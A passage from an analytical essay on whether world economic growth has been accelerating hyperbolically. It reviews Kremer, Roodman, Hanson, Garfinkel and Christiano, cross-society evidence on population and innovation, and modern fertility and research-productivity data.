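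This is strong evidence against the simple curve but weaker evidence against the model with shocks. A rough calculation from Roodman's fitted values puts GWP of $90 to 94 trillion between the 15th and 20th percentiles of the model's range for 2026. One such result would be unremarkable, but this one follows four earlier low values, and the model cannot adjust its predictions in response to the run.

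The model predicts growth from the current level of GWP alone, without using its recent growth rate. For the 2019 level, it predicts growth of about 7 percent a year, twice the average for the 2010s. So the forecast that GWP would reach infinity in 2047 assumes that the growth rate would double immediately. If growth instead started at the actual rate and accelerated with the same exponent, GWP would reach infinity around 2070.

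### What a good fit cannot show

The usual calculation of a standard error treats each error as independent of the last. When errors come in runs, each observation partly repeats the one before, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent observations would. For estimating a simple average, 37 observations with a correlation of 0.45 between neighbours provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Kremer's standard error and Roodman's 16-year margin are therefore probably too small.

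Runs of errors in the same direction also suggest that the equation leaves out a lasting influence. A plague can reasonably be treated as a random shock, but three decades of growth below the predicted rate probably have persistent causes, such as falling birth rates. Treating each slow decade as a separate random shock makes a return to fast growth look more likely than it is.

Graphs can hide this problem. Roodman plots GWP against the number of years left until 2047, with both axes logarithmic, so the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before 2047 takes up as much space as the stretch from 100 to 10. GWP then follows a nearly straight line, on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. But a slowdown lasting several decades would also look like a ripple, even though it matters far more for a forecast of the next 20 years.

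The fit also cannot show what caused the acceleration. Kremer points out that not every rising quantity fits as well as population does. The calendar year, for example, explains almost none of the variation in growth. But he found that a quantity growing exponentially over time could replace population in the regression if its growth rate were right. He knew of few economic quantities that grew this way, and preferred population because theory gave a reason for the link. That argument is fair, but it relies on the theory rather than the fit.

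Even if the historical relationship was real, it may have changed. Roodman uses the formula that links his two models to convert a B of 0.55 into returns to past ideas, φ, of about 0.2, which means that a given amount of research spending has stayed about equally productive over the long run. He derived a φ of −3 from modern American data, which corresponds to a B of only about 0.15 in the same formula. At that B, an economy growing at 3.6 percent a year would take nearly two centuries to explode. Even that slower explosion assumes that richer societies still turn part of their extra output into more people.

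Roodman offers the fit as an "outside view", a forecast based on the general historical pattern, to contrast with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. He thinks it suggests that the world economy is unstable and could accelerate again or collapse. Christiano finds continued acceleration plausible but draws an even weaker conclusion from the historical curves, "maybe, maybe not". The evidence supports his answer better than it supports any specific date. The instability follows from B being above zero, and observations since 1990 give little indication that B is still positive.

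## Fitting separate eras, or a single transition

The errors in Roodman's model suggest that growth may have stepped up and then levelled off. The economist Robin Hanson models history as a series of such steps between eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Ben Garfinkel doubts that the earlier eras were that regular, and thinks the evidence supports only one step, around the Industrial Revolution.

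### Three eras with their own doubling times

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) starts from DeLong's estimates of world output but replaces the oldest ones with figures based partly on genetic evidence, which put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

He first tried adding exponential curves together. The slowest-growing curve starts highest and makes up almost all of the total until a faster one overtakes it. He needed four curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two seem to match foraging and farming, and the last seems to match industry. The 58-year curve matches no obvious era and seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

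Hanson therefore replaced the sum with a formula that can make each change as sudden or as gradual as the data require:

total = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. Values above 1 make the new era take over more abruptly, and values between 0 and 1 make it take over more gradually. Three eras were then enough to fit the data.

| Era | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Growth in output due to this era |
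|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580-fold by 2000 |

Farming grew nearly 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 145 times as fast as farming. The parameter a measures how sharp each transition was. It is 2.4 for the change to farming, which was sharp, and Hanson explains this by competition, since farmers and foragers wanted the same land and labour. It is only 0.094 for the change to industry, which was more gradual. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology in turn improved farming, so the two grew together.

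In the model, once industry has taken over completely, the world economy doubles every 6.3 years, which means growing 11.6 percent a year. The economy has never doubled that quickly, and in the model industry's takeover was only half complete in 2020. Hanson's fitted values imply the following growth rates during the transition.

| Year | Growth of world output in the three-era model |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.13% |
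| 1700 | 0.47% |
| 1800 | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 5.1% |
| 2020 | 5.7% |

So the "step" to industry is five centuries of continuous acceleration, and over that period the model is hard to tell apart from a hyperbola. Like a hyperbola, it also overestimates recent growth. By Roodman's figures, world output grew 3.6 percent a year in the 2010s. Hanson's data include DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which would raise that to about 4.3 percent, but the model requires about 5.5 percent.

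Hanson suggests that fast growth didn't start earlier because a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then starts as a small sector growing at its own pace. Hanson looked for activities that were already growing at the industrial pace before the economy as a whole was. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that the exchange of knowledge among specialists is what sets the industrial era apart.

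### What two transitions can support

To project a fourth era, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier eras had. He calculated two speedup factors from the economy's past transitions and a third from animal evolution. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the foraging economy grew about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing the current era's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

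The date is much less certain. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

The projected speed also depends on the formula. The four added curves give a next doubling time of between 2½ weeks and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), in which Hanson announced an early version of the work, gives a range of one month to four years. *The Great Cycle Rule*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives about a month.

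Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The sum of four curves implied 35-fold growth over the next century, and actual growth was 37-fold. The three-era model implied only 22-fold growth, because in it industry did not become dominant until around 2060. These are respectable forecasts, but industrial growth was already under way by 1900. Testing whether the method can predict a new era would require using only data from before that era began.

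We can infer very little about a third transition from two past ones. If the two economic speed-ups are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula gives a 95 percent range for the next doubling time of about an hour to about 12 years. Growth at the 12-year end would be slower than in the industrial era. Adding the brain figure narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating brain size as an earlier economy, though Hanson says it isn't obviously comparable.

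The inputs are also uncertain. Growth from 10,000 people in 2 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, so the forager doubling time comes almost entirely from two rough guesses. Even the number of transitions is a choice. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* puts the start of lasting shifts to settled life, farming, inequality, warfare, cities and states between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. Hanson's model treats all of these as one transition. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post that also divides history into eras, points out that even if the approach is right, there is "extremely sparse information" about the time between transitions.

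Nielsen divides similar population figures into different eras. In his fit, population grew hyperbolically from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950. Between the first two periods the growth rate dropped from about 0.25 to 0.06 percent a year. He finds no break at the Industrial Revolution, and argues that a hyperbola only looks like stagnation followed by a takeoff. The population estimates are smooth and largely guesswork, so they can't rule out a break, but his result shows how much the choice of eras depends on who fits them.

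### Garfinkel's case for one transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel compares the long acceleration with a single transition, in which growth rates rose over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution because a barrier fell or a new feedback began. He regards Hanson's three exponentials as the neatest alternative to a hyperbola, but not the most likely. He guesses that growth rates before industrialization varied irregularly below a rough upper limit.

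His regression for the period up to 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. He also ran a series of regressions, starting from 10,000 BC and adding one later date at a time. B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, the acceleration again became significant only around the Industrial Revolution.

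Garfinkel points out that a single jump in the growth rate can look like hyperbolic growth. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2 percent a year, a regression on the whole record would still give a B well above zero. Kremer's result for the full million years therefore can't show that growth was accelerating before industrialization.

The regression up to 1700 doesn't show that growth was steady, either. Its range reaches 0.5, which is Korotayev's exponent for world output and just below Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel himself gives the result little weight because the figures are so unreliable.

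His positive case relies more on how different the two kinds of economy were. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscle, and could move goods and news only as fast as wind or animals allowed. Almost everyone was poor and uneducated, and most people were unfree. Many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist, hostility to commerce was common, and few people believed that material progress was possible. Organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. If several of these conditions held growth back, removing them could have raised it even without an earlier trend.

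Garfinkel adds that the prominent economic historians he has read favour a transition. One of them, Joel Mokyr, argues that earlier breakthroughs such as the water mill and the printing press often transformed an industry, but progress then slowed or stopped. After 1760, he argues, one advance kept leading to others. These historians draw on much more than population totals, though they disagree about what caused the change.

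In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, another economic historian, Anton Howes, described how a smooth curve can hide such separate events. Each innovation gives a large boost to its first users and less to later ones, until everyone who can use it does. Tractors, for instance, eventually reach every farm that can use them. Total output seems to grow smoothly when many such boosts come close together, and to stagnate when they are far apart. The size of the affected industry matters too. A remarkable improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming.

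### Robert Allen's tipping point

Robert Allen's account of British industrialisation shows how a barrier might fall. As Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade networks caused a boom in England, especially in textiles, which raised wages. England also had large, accessible coal deposits, and people were already burning coal in place of wood. Work in trade and manufacturing encouraged more people to learn to read and calculate.

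High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent machines that replaced workers. Suppose a machine does one worker's job and costs 10 shillings a week to run. An employer who pays the worker 15 shillings a week will want it, but one who pays 6 will not, even if both know how to build it. The Malthusian condition kept labour cheap in most of the world, so most employers had little reason to develop such machines.

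This helps explain the old puzzle of why nobody made the early inventions of the Industrial Revolution sooner or somewhere else, even though they were not scientifically difficult. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, finds the theory appealing partly for this reason, and stresses that high wages are Allen's distinctive contribution to an account with many causes.

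Growth became self-sustaining when the new machines made workers more productive, which raised wages and so strengthened the incentive to invent more machines. Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through invention, and it spread to other countries.

Allen's explanation fits the nineteenth century better than the three centuries before it. Garfinkel acknowledges that coal mattered little to overall growth before 1800, and attributes much of the earlier rise to wider trade and crops from the Americas. Paul Christiano replied that if those conditions greatly accelerated growth before the tipping point, that acceleration is most of what a forecaster needs to understand.

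### Christiano's objections to separate eras

A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any history better, so a better fit is weaker evidence for it. Hanson's three-era model has eight such numbers (a starting level and a growth rate for each era, and a value of *a* for each change), while Roodman's has four. Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for a simple hyperbola, but that hyperbola has no random shocks and reaches infinity in 2004. Christiano fitted separate curves to histories simulated by a model of continuous growth with random shocks, and the fits looked good even though the simulations contained no separate eras.

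He also argued that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and that these are the only data Garfinkel considers at all reliable. The growth rate kept rising over those centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. Hanson's model can fit this rise only if the transition to industry is extremely slow. Garfinkel replied that a transition need not look like two exponentials joined together, especially worldwide, because new methods reached different countries at different times. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows a transition of any shape is very hard to test.

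Christiano suspected that people take the three eras seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in an agricultural and an industrial revolution. In his view, Garfinkel can't dismiss the population figures as guesswork and then rely on a belief with a similar basis. He found a sudden change more plausible for farming than for industry. Total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow. If the amount found is roughly constant while the amount farmed grows steadily, total food will grow noticeably faster once farming supplies a large share.

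For the Industrial Revolution, he thought Garfinkel's long list of differences counted against a sudden change. If energy, schooling, finance, law and research all affect growth, and each improves at its own time, total growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that these factors changed within the same few centuries and that one change may have set off the next, but he admitted that historians' accounts of this chain are never quite satisfying. Those accounts explain the Industrial Revolution in more detail than population size does, but nobody has shown that the changes had to happen together.

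### Counting years or doublings

Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how much each period of history should count. Christiano expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. So a thousand years without acceleration would mean little among early farmers, whose output barely doubled in that time, but a lot today.

By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BC and 1820, and nearly seven more times by 2019. The years since 1820 are less than 2 percent of the full period but contain more than 40 percent of the doublings. Christiano therefore treated the farming period before 1500 as only about a third of the relevant evidence. In his view, discarding the unreliable figures from that period mostly returns him to his initial uncertainty.

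Forecasts of another acceleration depend heavily on whether past ones are counted per year or per doubling of output. Hanson's model has two accelerations in 2 million years, which gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of another in any given century. But output doubled only about 26 times over that period. If it keeps doubling every 20 years or so, counting by doublings gives about a 1 in 3 chance per century. With only two events to go on, that second estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 75 percent.

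Counting by doublings seems better if growth depends on what people produce and invent, since people produce and invent far more in a modern decade than they did in an ancient century. But it also gives more weight to recent decades, when growth did not accelerate, and Christiano accepted that those decades make continued stagnation more likely.

### Roodman's replies and his concession

In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman first objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when it matters more for the future whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed, and said that, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700, he would count an estimate significantly below 0.5 as evidence against the long acceleration.

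Roodman also wanted each side to specify what kinds of error its model allows, because any curve can fit any history if the errors can follow any pattern. He made the same point about Garfinkel's example of a single jump after 1700. A hyperbola fitted to such a history would leave long runs of errors in the same direction, and Kremer had checked for those. But Kremer found such runs, and so did Roodman in his own model, which weakens this reply.

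His theoretical objection is better. As far as he knew, nobody had written down a simple set of equations that produces separate eras by making the economy's growth depend on its present state. Hanson's added curves depend only on the date. Taken literally, they mean that the industrial economy already existed in the Stone Age but was too small to notice. Traced backwards, the 15-year curve falls below one person's subsistence income in the early fifteenth century, so before then it can't describe the activity of any real group of people.

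This is a strong objection to an endless series of eras but a much weaker one to a single transition, because in Galor and Weil's schooling model a transition follows from the state of the economy.

Roodman then conceded that the apparent revolutions were probably more than random noise around one long trend, because his model had failed to predict nineteenth-century growth. He found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and put "significant weight" on the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

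### What each view implies for the future

If the long acceleration was real and its cause still operates, the growth rate should rise again without any new kind of event. If growth comes in eras, the rate could stay near its present level for a long time and then change abruptly. Hanson notes that even a fairly slow new era, with output doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would last only 40 years. Output would grow about a million-fold in that time. Roodman extended this reasoning to an era with doublings measured in days, which could give way within days to one with doublings measured in seconds. Growth in separate eras could therefore still lead to the explosion it seemed to avoid.

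Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that both views leave a good chance of explosive growth this century. It describes Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess, but says there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The second point matters more because the projection of doublings in weeks depends entirely on such a pattern. In the abstract for a later version, Hanson writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

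If growth sped up in a one-off transition, there is much less reason to expect it to explode. It might continue at roughly its modern rate. It might also fade, as one commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested, if there are only so many transformative inventions and people have already made most of them.

Yet Garfinkel advised keeping our "seatbelts buckled" whichever view is right. If the episodic view is right and the growth rate has jumped twice, he wrote, a forecaster who knew nothing else should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. One simple rule for such cases, which adds one success and one failure to the record, would give 75 percent.

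His estimate includes no date, so centuries of ordinary growth could come before the next jump. It also assumes that future jumps will resemble past ones. If industry grew faster than farming because people overcame particular barriers, such as the limits of muscle power and widespread illiteracy, another jump would require another barrier that people could remove, and we can't learn from growth records whether one exists.

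## Comparing societies: did larger populations innovate more?

The world has only one history, so global data can't show what would have happened with fewer people. Population, technology, trade and writing all grew over the same millennia, and any of them might have sped up the others. Under the Malthusian condition, better technology supports more people, so large populations and good technology should go together even if the extra people contribute no new ideas.

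Comparing societies that had no contact with each other comes closer to an experiment, because each had to rely on its own ideas. Ideally, their sizes would also have depended on something other than their technology. Kremer found such a case in the regions that rising seas separated after the last ice age.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Melting ice flooded the land bridges between these regions from around 10,000 BC, and almost no ideas passed between them until Europeans began crossing the oceans. Kremer assumed that the regions started with similar technology and population density, so those with more land began with more people. If more people have more ideas, technology should have improved faster in the larger regions and ended up supporting a denser population.

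| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Farming, cities, iron tools, ocean-going ships |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Foraging, without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | Last inhabitants died about 4,000 years after isolation |

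The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

These odds make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out other advantages of larger regions. The match is also less exact for population density, because estimates for Tasmania range from below Australia's to well above it. Kremer replies that Tasmania probably had fewer people per area of good land than Australia, since more than half of Australia is desert.

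He also tried to predict the densities themselves, using what he called "heroic assumptions". He started every region at 0.03 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BC and set the strength of the population effect so that the model matched the Old World's actual density in 1500. The model then predicts densities of 0.031 for Tasmania, 0.034 for Australia and 0.056 for the Americas. It correctly implies that density in small regions would barely change in 11,500 years, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one.

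The calculation also needs a population effect about six times as strong as the one in Kremer's regression on world population. With an effect that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. The prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if the starting world population is 10 million instead of 4 million and sub-Saharan Africa is a separate region. The model can therefore explain the order of the regions much better than the size of the gaps between them.

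### What larger regions had besides people

Larger regions may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* cites Jared Diamond's point that Australia had no major crops or animals suitable for domestication until Europeans brought some. Even with a larger population, Australians might have remained foragers. The essay also notes that larger habitats tend to contain more species. A large landmass could therefore have developed farming early without having more inventors.

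There is good evidence that these species mattered. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, used the number of wild species that people could domesticate to predict when farming began in each country. Where the species led to earlier farming, population was denser thousands of years later. Domestication still required people, and a defender of Kremer could argue that a larger population made more attempts. But people couldn't domesticate animals that didn't live in their region, and five regions are too few to separate the effect of population size from the effect of species.

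Climate may matter too. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, conclude that before farming, population density depended much more on climate than on technology. In their model, foragers become very good at gathering the foods they already use, then stop improving because each food has a maximum yield. They learn nothing about the foods they ignore. When the climate improves, population grows until some foragers turn to those other foods, and over generations people get better at gathering and preparing them.

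In this model, a larger population helps innovation mainly by pushing people towards new foods, and technology can stay the same for thousands of years if the climate doesn't change. Dow and Reed also warn that some estimates of early world population are just the inhabited area multiplied by the population density of modern foragers. These estimates rise whenever people settle a new continent, even if nobody has invented anything.

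### Toolkits on islands and among foragers

Anthropologists have looked for the same effect in larger samples by counting the tools of small societies. Much of this work follows a 2004 model by Joseph Henrich, in which learners copy the most skilled person in the older generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. In a large group, somebody will probably surpass the old master, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small group, perhaps nobody will, and the skill declines. The equation is

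change in average skill = spread × (0.58 + ln N) − loss

N is the number of people who learn from each other, the loss is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and the spread is how much copies vary. If the loss is seven times the spread, skill improves only when N is above about 600.

The logarithm makes this effect much weaker than the one in Kremer's model. Growing from 1,000 to 2,000 people speeds up learning by as much as growing from 1 billion to 2 billion, whereas in Kremer's simple model each doubling of population doubles the rate of progress. If "skill" means the logarithm of technology, Henrich's equation and the Malthusian condition together make population grow superexponentially, but not to infinity in finite time. So even firm evidence for Henrich's model would support only a weaker version of the loop.

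Henrich designed the model to explain an apparent loss of skills in Tasmania after the sea cut it off. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that such a loss happened. The only objects Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which they had made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. This is a good reply to the claim that Tasmanian technology declined, but it doesn't explain why Tasmanians lacked so many tools that mainland Australians had.

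The best evidence for an effect of population comes from the Pacific. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shore-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A log-log regression across the ten societies implies that an island with ten times as many people had nearly twice as many kinds of tools. Population accounts for about 65 percent of the variation, and the relationship remains without Hawaii.

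Contact with other islands may also have helped. Chuuk, with 9,200 people and frequent contact, had 40 kinds of tools, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and frequent contact, had only 19, so ten societies are too few to measure the effect of contact.

Foragers do not show the same pattern. An earlier study by Mark Collard and his co-authors covered 20 forager groups from several continents and found no effect of population. Toolkits varied instead with temperature and plant growth, the study's measures of the risk of running out of food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) covered 40 groups of farmers and herders and found an effect. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total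 number of parts. Allowing for rainfall and temperature made little difference.

Vaesen and his co-authors counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation. Only the Pacific study and the study of farmers and herders supported the population explanation. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that several of the six negative studies use much the same data and that one contains no test.

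They also argue that the negative studies measure the wrong population. The relevant population in the model is the number of people who learn from each other, and many of the foragers in western North America belonged to trading networks that spread baskets, bows and shell money over long distances. One dataset lists nine Shoshone groups as separate societies, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. Expecting the smaller of such groups to have fewer kinds of tools is like expecting a small American city to use fewer kinds than a large one.

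That is a serious objection, but Collard and colleagues used the same kind of population figures for farmers and found an effect. They suggest that foragers may share information more widely, or that population starts to matter only above a certain size, since their largest forager group had about 12,000 people. Dwight Read disputes even the Pacific result in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still describes the hypothesis as "highly debated".

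Laboratory experiments conflict too. Henrich and his co-authors cite several in which larger groups did better. In one, participants learned to make both a simple tool and a more rewarding complex one, and small groups were more likely to lose the complex one for good. However, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over the generations when participants saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because that was too much to remember.

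Even if population and toolkits were consistently linked, the direction of cause would be unclear, because better fishing tools feed more people. Kremer's comparison has fewer cases than the toolkit studies but provides stronger evidence about cause, because technology did not affect how much land lay above sea level.

### Better technology, but not better living standards

Ashraf and Galor tested the opposite direction, from technology to population. If the Malthusian condition held, countries with better technology or land should have had more people per square kilometre without being richer. They used the time since a country took up farming as a stand-in for its technology, because countries that farmed earlier tended to have better writing, metalworking and transport later. They measured land quality from soil, temperature and the share of land suitable for crops.

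The table gives their estimates for countries with figures for both population and income. Each entry is the percentage change in density or income that goes with a 1 percent longer history of farming or 1 percent better land.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming: density | Longer farming: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
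| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The effects on density are all statistically significant, while none of those on income are. In a larger sample of 147 countries, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with 1.09 percent higher density in 1500. The comparison based on domesticable species covers 96 countries and gives a larger effect, 2.08 percent. This result makes it less likely that some other advantage produced both early farming and dense population.

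Ashraf and Galor also compared changes within countries. Where technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population density rose more over the following thousand years, but income hardly changed. This helps rule out permanent differences between countries, such as access to the sea, as the explanation for the result.

The data are weaker than the statistics suggest. The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, whose methods may have built in some of the link between technology and density. The income figures come from Maddison and cover few countries. For 1500, the estimated income effect is 0.16, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. Better technology may therefore have made people a little richer, but the estimates fit the view that most of the gain went into supporting more people.

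This is good evidence for the Malthusian link, but not for the claim that more people have more ideas. As Ashraf and Galor point out, their prediction also follows from Hansen and Prescott's model, in which technology improves at the same pace regardless of population size.

### China and the spread of ideas

China seems to be the obvious counterexample to Kremer's model, because it had more people than Europe but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. By Kremer's figures, China's population was 110 million in 1500 and 330 million in 1800, while Europe's was 81 million and 180 million.

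Kremer's answer, as for Belgium and Zaire, is that connected societies can use each other's inventions. Europeans were using paper and gunpowder, both Chinese inventions, centuries before they built factories. Britain could therefore draw on potential inventors across the whole connected Old World. On this view, the model predicts that the Old World would industrialise before the Americas or Australia, but not which Old World country would do so first.

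He adds that institutions and income can make people in one country more inventive than people in another for long periods. These differences may average out over thousands of years but still determine which country leads in a particular century. That is plausible, but it means the number of inventors explains very little about why industrialisation began in Britain and not in China. Robert Allen's account, which emphasises high wages and cheap coal, is more useful for that question.

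The answer also makes the theory harder to test. If every connected society draws on the same ideas, we learn little by comparing China with Europe, and the main test left is to compare regions that had no contact. Kremer ran separate regressions for Europe, China and India from 200 BC to 1975, and in all three, population grew faster when it was larger. But the three populations mostly rose together, so each could be a proxy for the population of the whole Old World.

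### When English productivity began to rise

Wage records can help show when productivity rose in England, the first country to industrialise. Wages alone are misleading, because they also rise when population falls, as they did after the Black Death. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson account for this by estimating how wages normally responded to population. If wages were higher than expected for the population size, productivity had probably improved.

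They find no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600. Productivity then rose slowly, and faster from about 1810. Growth therefore started well over a century before the first factories, and before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with creating the institutions that made growth possible. This counts against a sudden start in the late eighteenth century, but 350 years without growth followed by a lasting rise doesn't look like one smooth acceleration either.

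The long flat period is less damaging to Kremer's model than it appears. In his figures, world population grew by about half between 1250 and 1600. In the simple model, technology has to improve by only about 15 percent over those 350 years to support that growth. Wage records may be too noisy to distinguish a gain that small from no gain.

The timing of the change is harder for him to explain. By his figures, world population was no larger in 1650 than in 1600, so a growing number of inventors can't easily explain why English productivity started to rise in those years. Ideas from earlier population growth might have reached England late, but a change within England, or in its trade with the rest of the world, is a simpler explanation.

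## Modern measurements: which links in the loop still work

Censuses, birth registers and national accounts now cover most of the world, so economists can check separately whether output still produces people, whether people still produce ideas, and whether ideas still raise output. Higher output no longer leads to more people. People still produce ideas, but each percentage gain in technology takes many times more researchers than it did in the 1930s. The effect of ideas on output is the hardest to measure, and a weakening there may account for some of the decline that economists attribute to the production of ideas.

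### From output to people

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. DataReportal, using UN figures, puts it at roughly 1.2 percent in the early 2000s and 0.8 percent in the year to October 2025. Between 1968 and 2025, population rose from about 3.5 billion to 8.25 billion. The figures for those two years give an exponent B of about −1.1 in the growth equation. If B were exactly −1, the world would gain the same number of people every year. The actual gain was roughly constant, at about 75 million in 1968 and 69 million in the latest year, although it passed 90 million around 1990.

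World output grew about fivefold over the same decades, but the gains went into higher incomes and longer lives instead of more births. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, women worldwide had an average of five births in the 1950s and 2.3 more recently. The link from output to population still partly works, because more children survive in richer societies, but further gains add few people once nearly all children survive.

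The link broke much earlier in the richest countries. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates the break to about 1880, when families there began having fewer children as output rose. World population growth kept speeding up for most of the next 90 years because poorer countries went through the demographic transition later.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, home to 28 percent of the world's people. The UN had not replaced these projections by late October 2026, but recent births suggest they are too high.

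*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think world fertility has probably just fallen below the replacement rate, two decades before the UN expected. They put this rate, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant, at about 2.2 for the world, higher than the usual 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. Population would still grow for a while, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The economists expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, compared with the UN's 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

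Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. That implies the UN had projected about 17.7 million births in these countries, roughly one in eight of the world's total. Countries that publish births promptly are probably not the ones with the highest fertility, so the UN could still be right about much of Africa. But the error is large for such a short-range forecast.

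Fertility fell as incomes rose in country after country, and Kremer and Jones both built this into their models. But fertility is now also falling where incomes are low, so a reversed link, with more output leading to fewer people, does not fully explain the decline. Yamada (2026), in *Sustainability Challenges of Entering Population Decline at Low Income Levels*, describes low- and middle-income countries whose fertility is falling at earlier stages of development than in past cases. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest falls in such countries and among poorer, less-educated women. They conclude that the pattern is not explained by income, housing costs, childcare, women's education or urbanisation.

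Income therefore seems to control births less than it would if its link to population growth had simply reversed. If income did control births, population would keep growing quickly wherever people stayed poor, which looks less and less likely. Money does not easily restore births either. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 budget year, after its fertility rate had fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. The link is better described as broken than reversed, because extra output no longer makes population grow faster, and population may soon shrink whatever happens to output.

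### From people to ideas

While population growth slowed, the number of researchers kept rising quickly. The standard study of what they achieved is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple identity:

technology growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

For the American economy, they measure technology growth by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The result is the number of such workers the money could have hired, so it also counts money spent on equipment.

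By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, halving about every 14 years.

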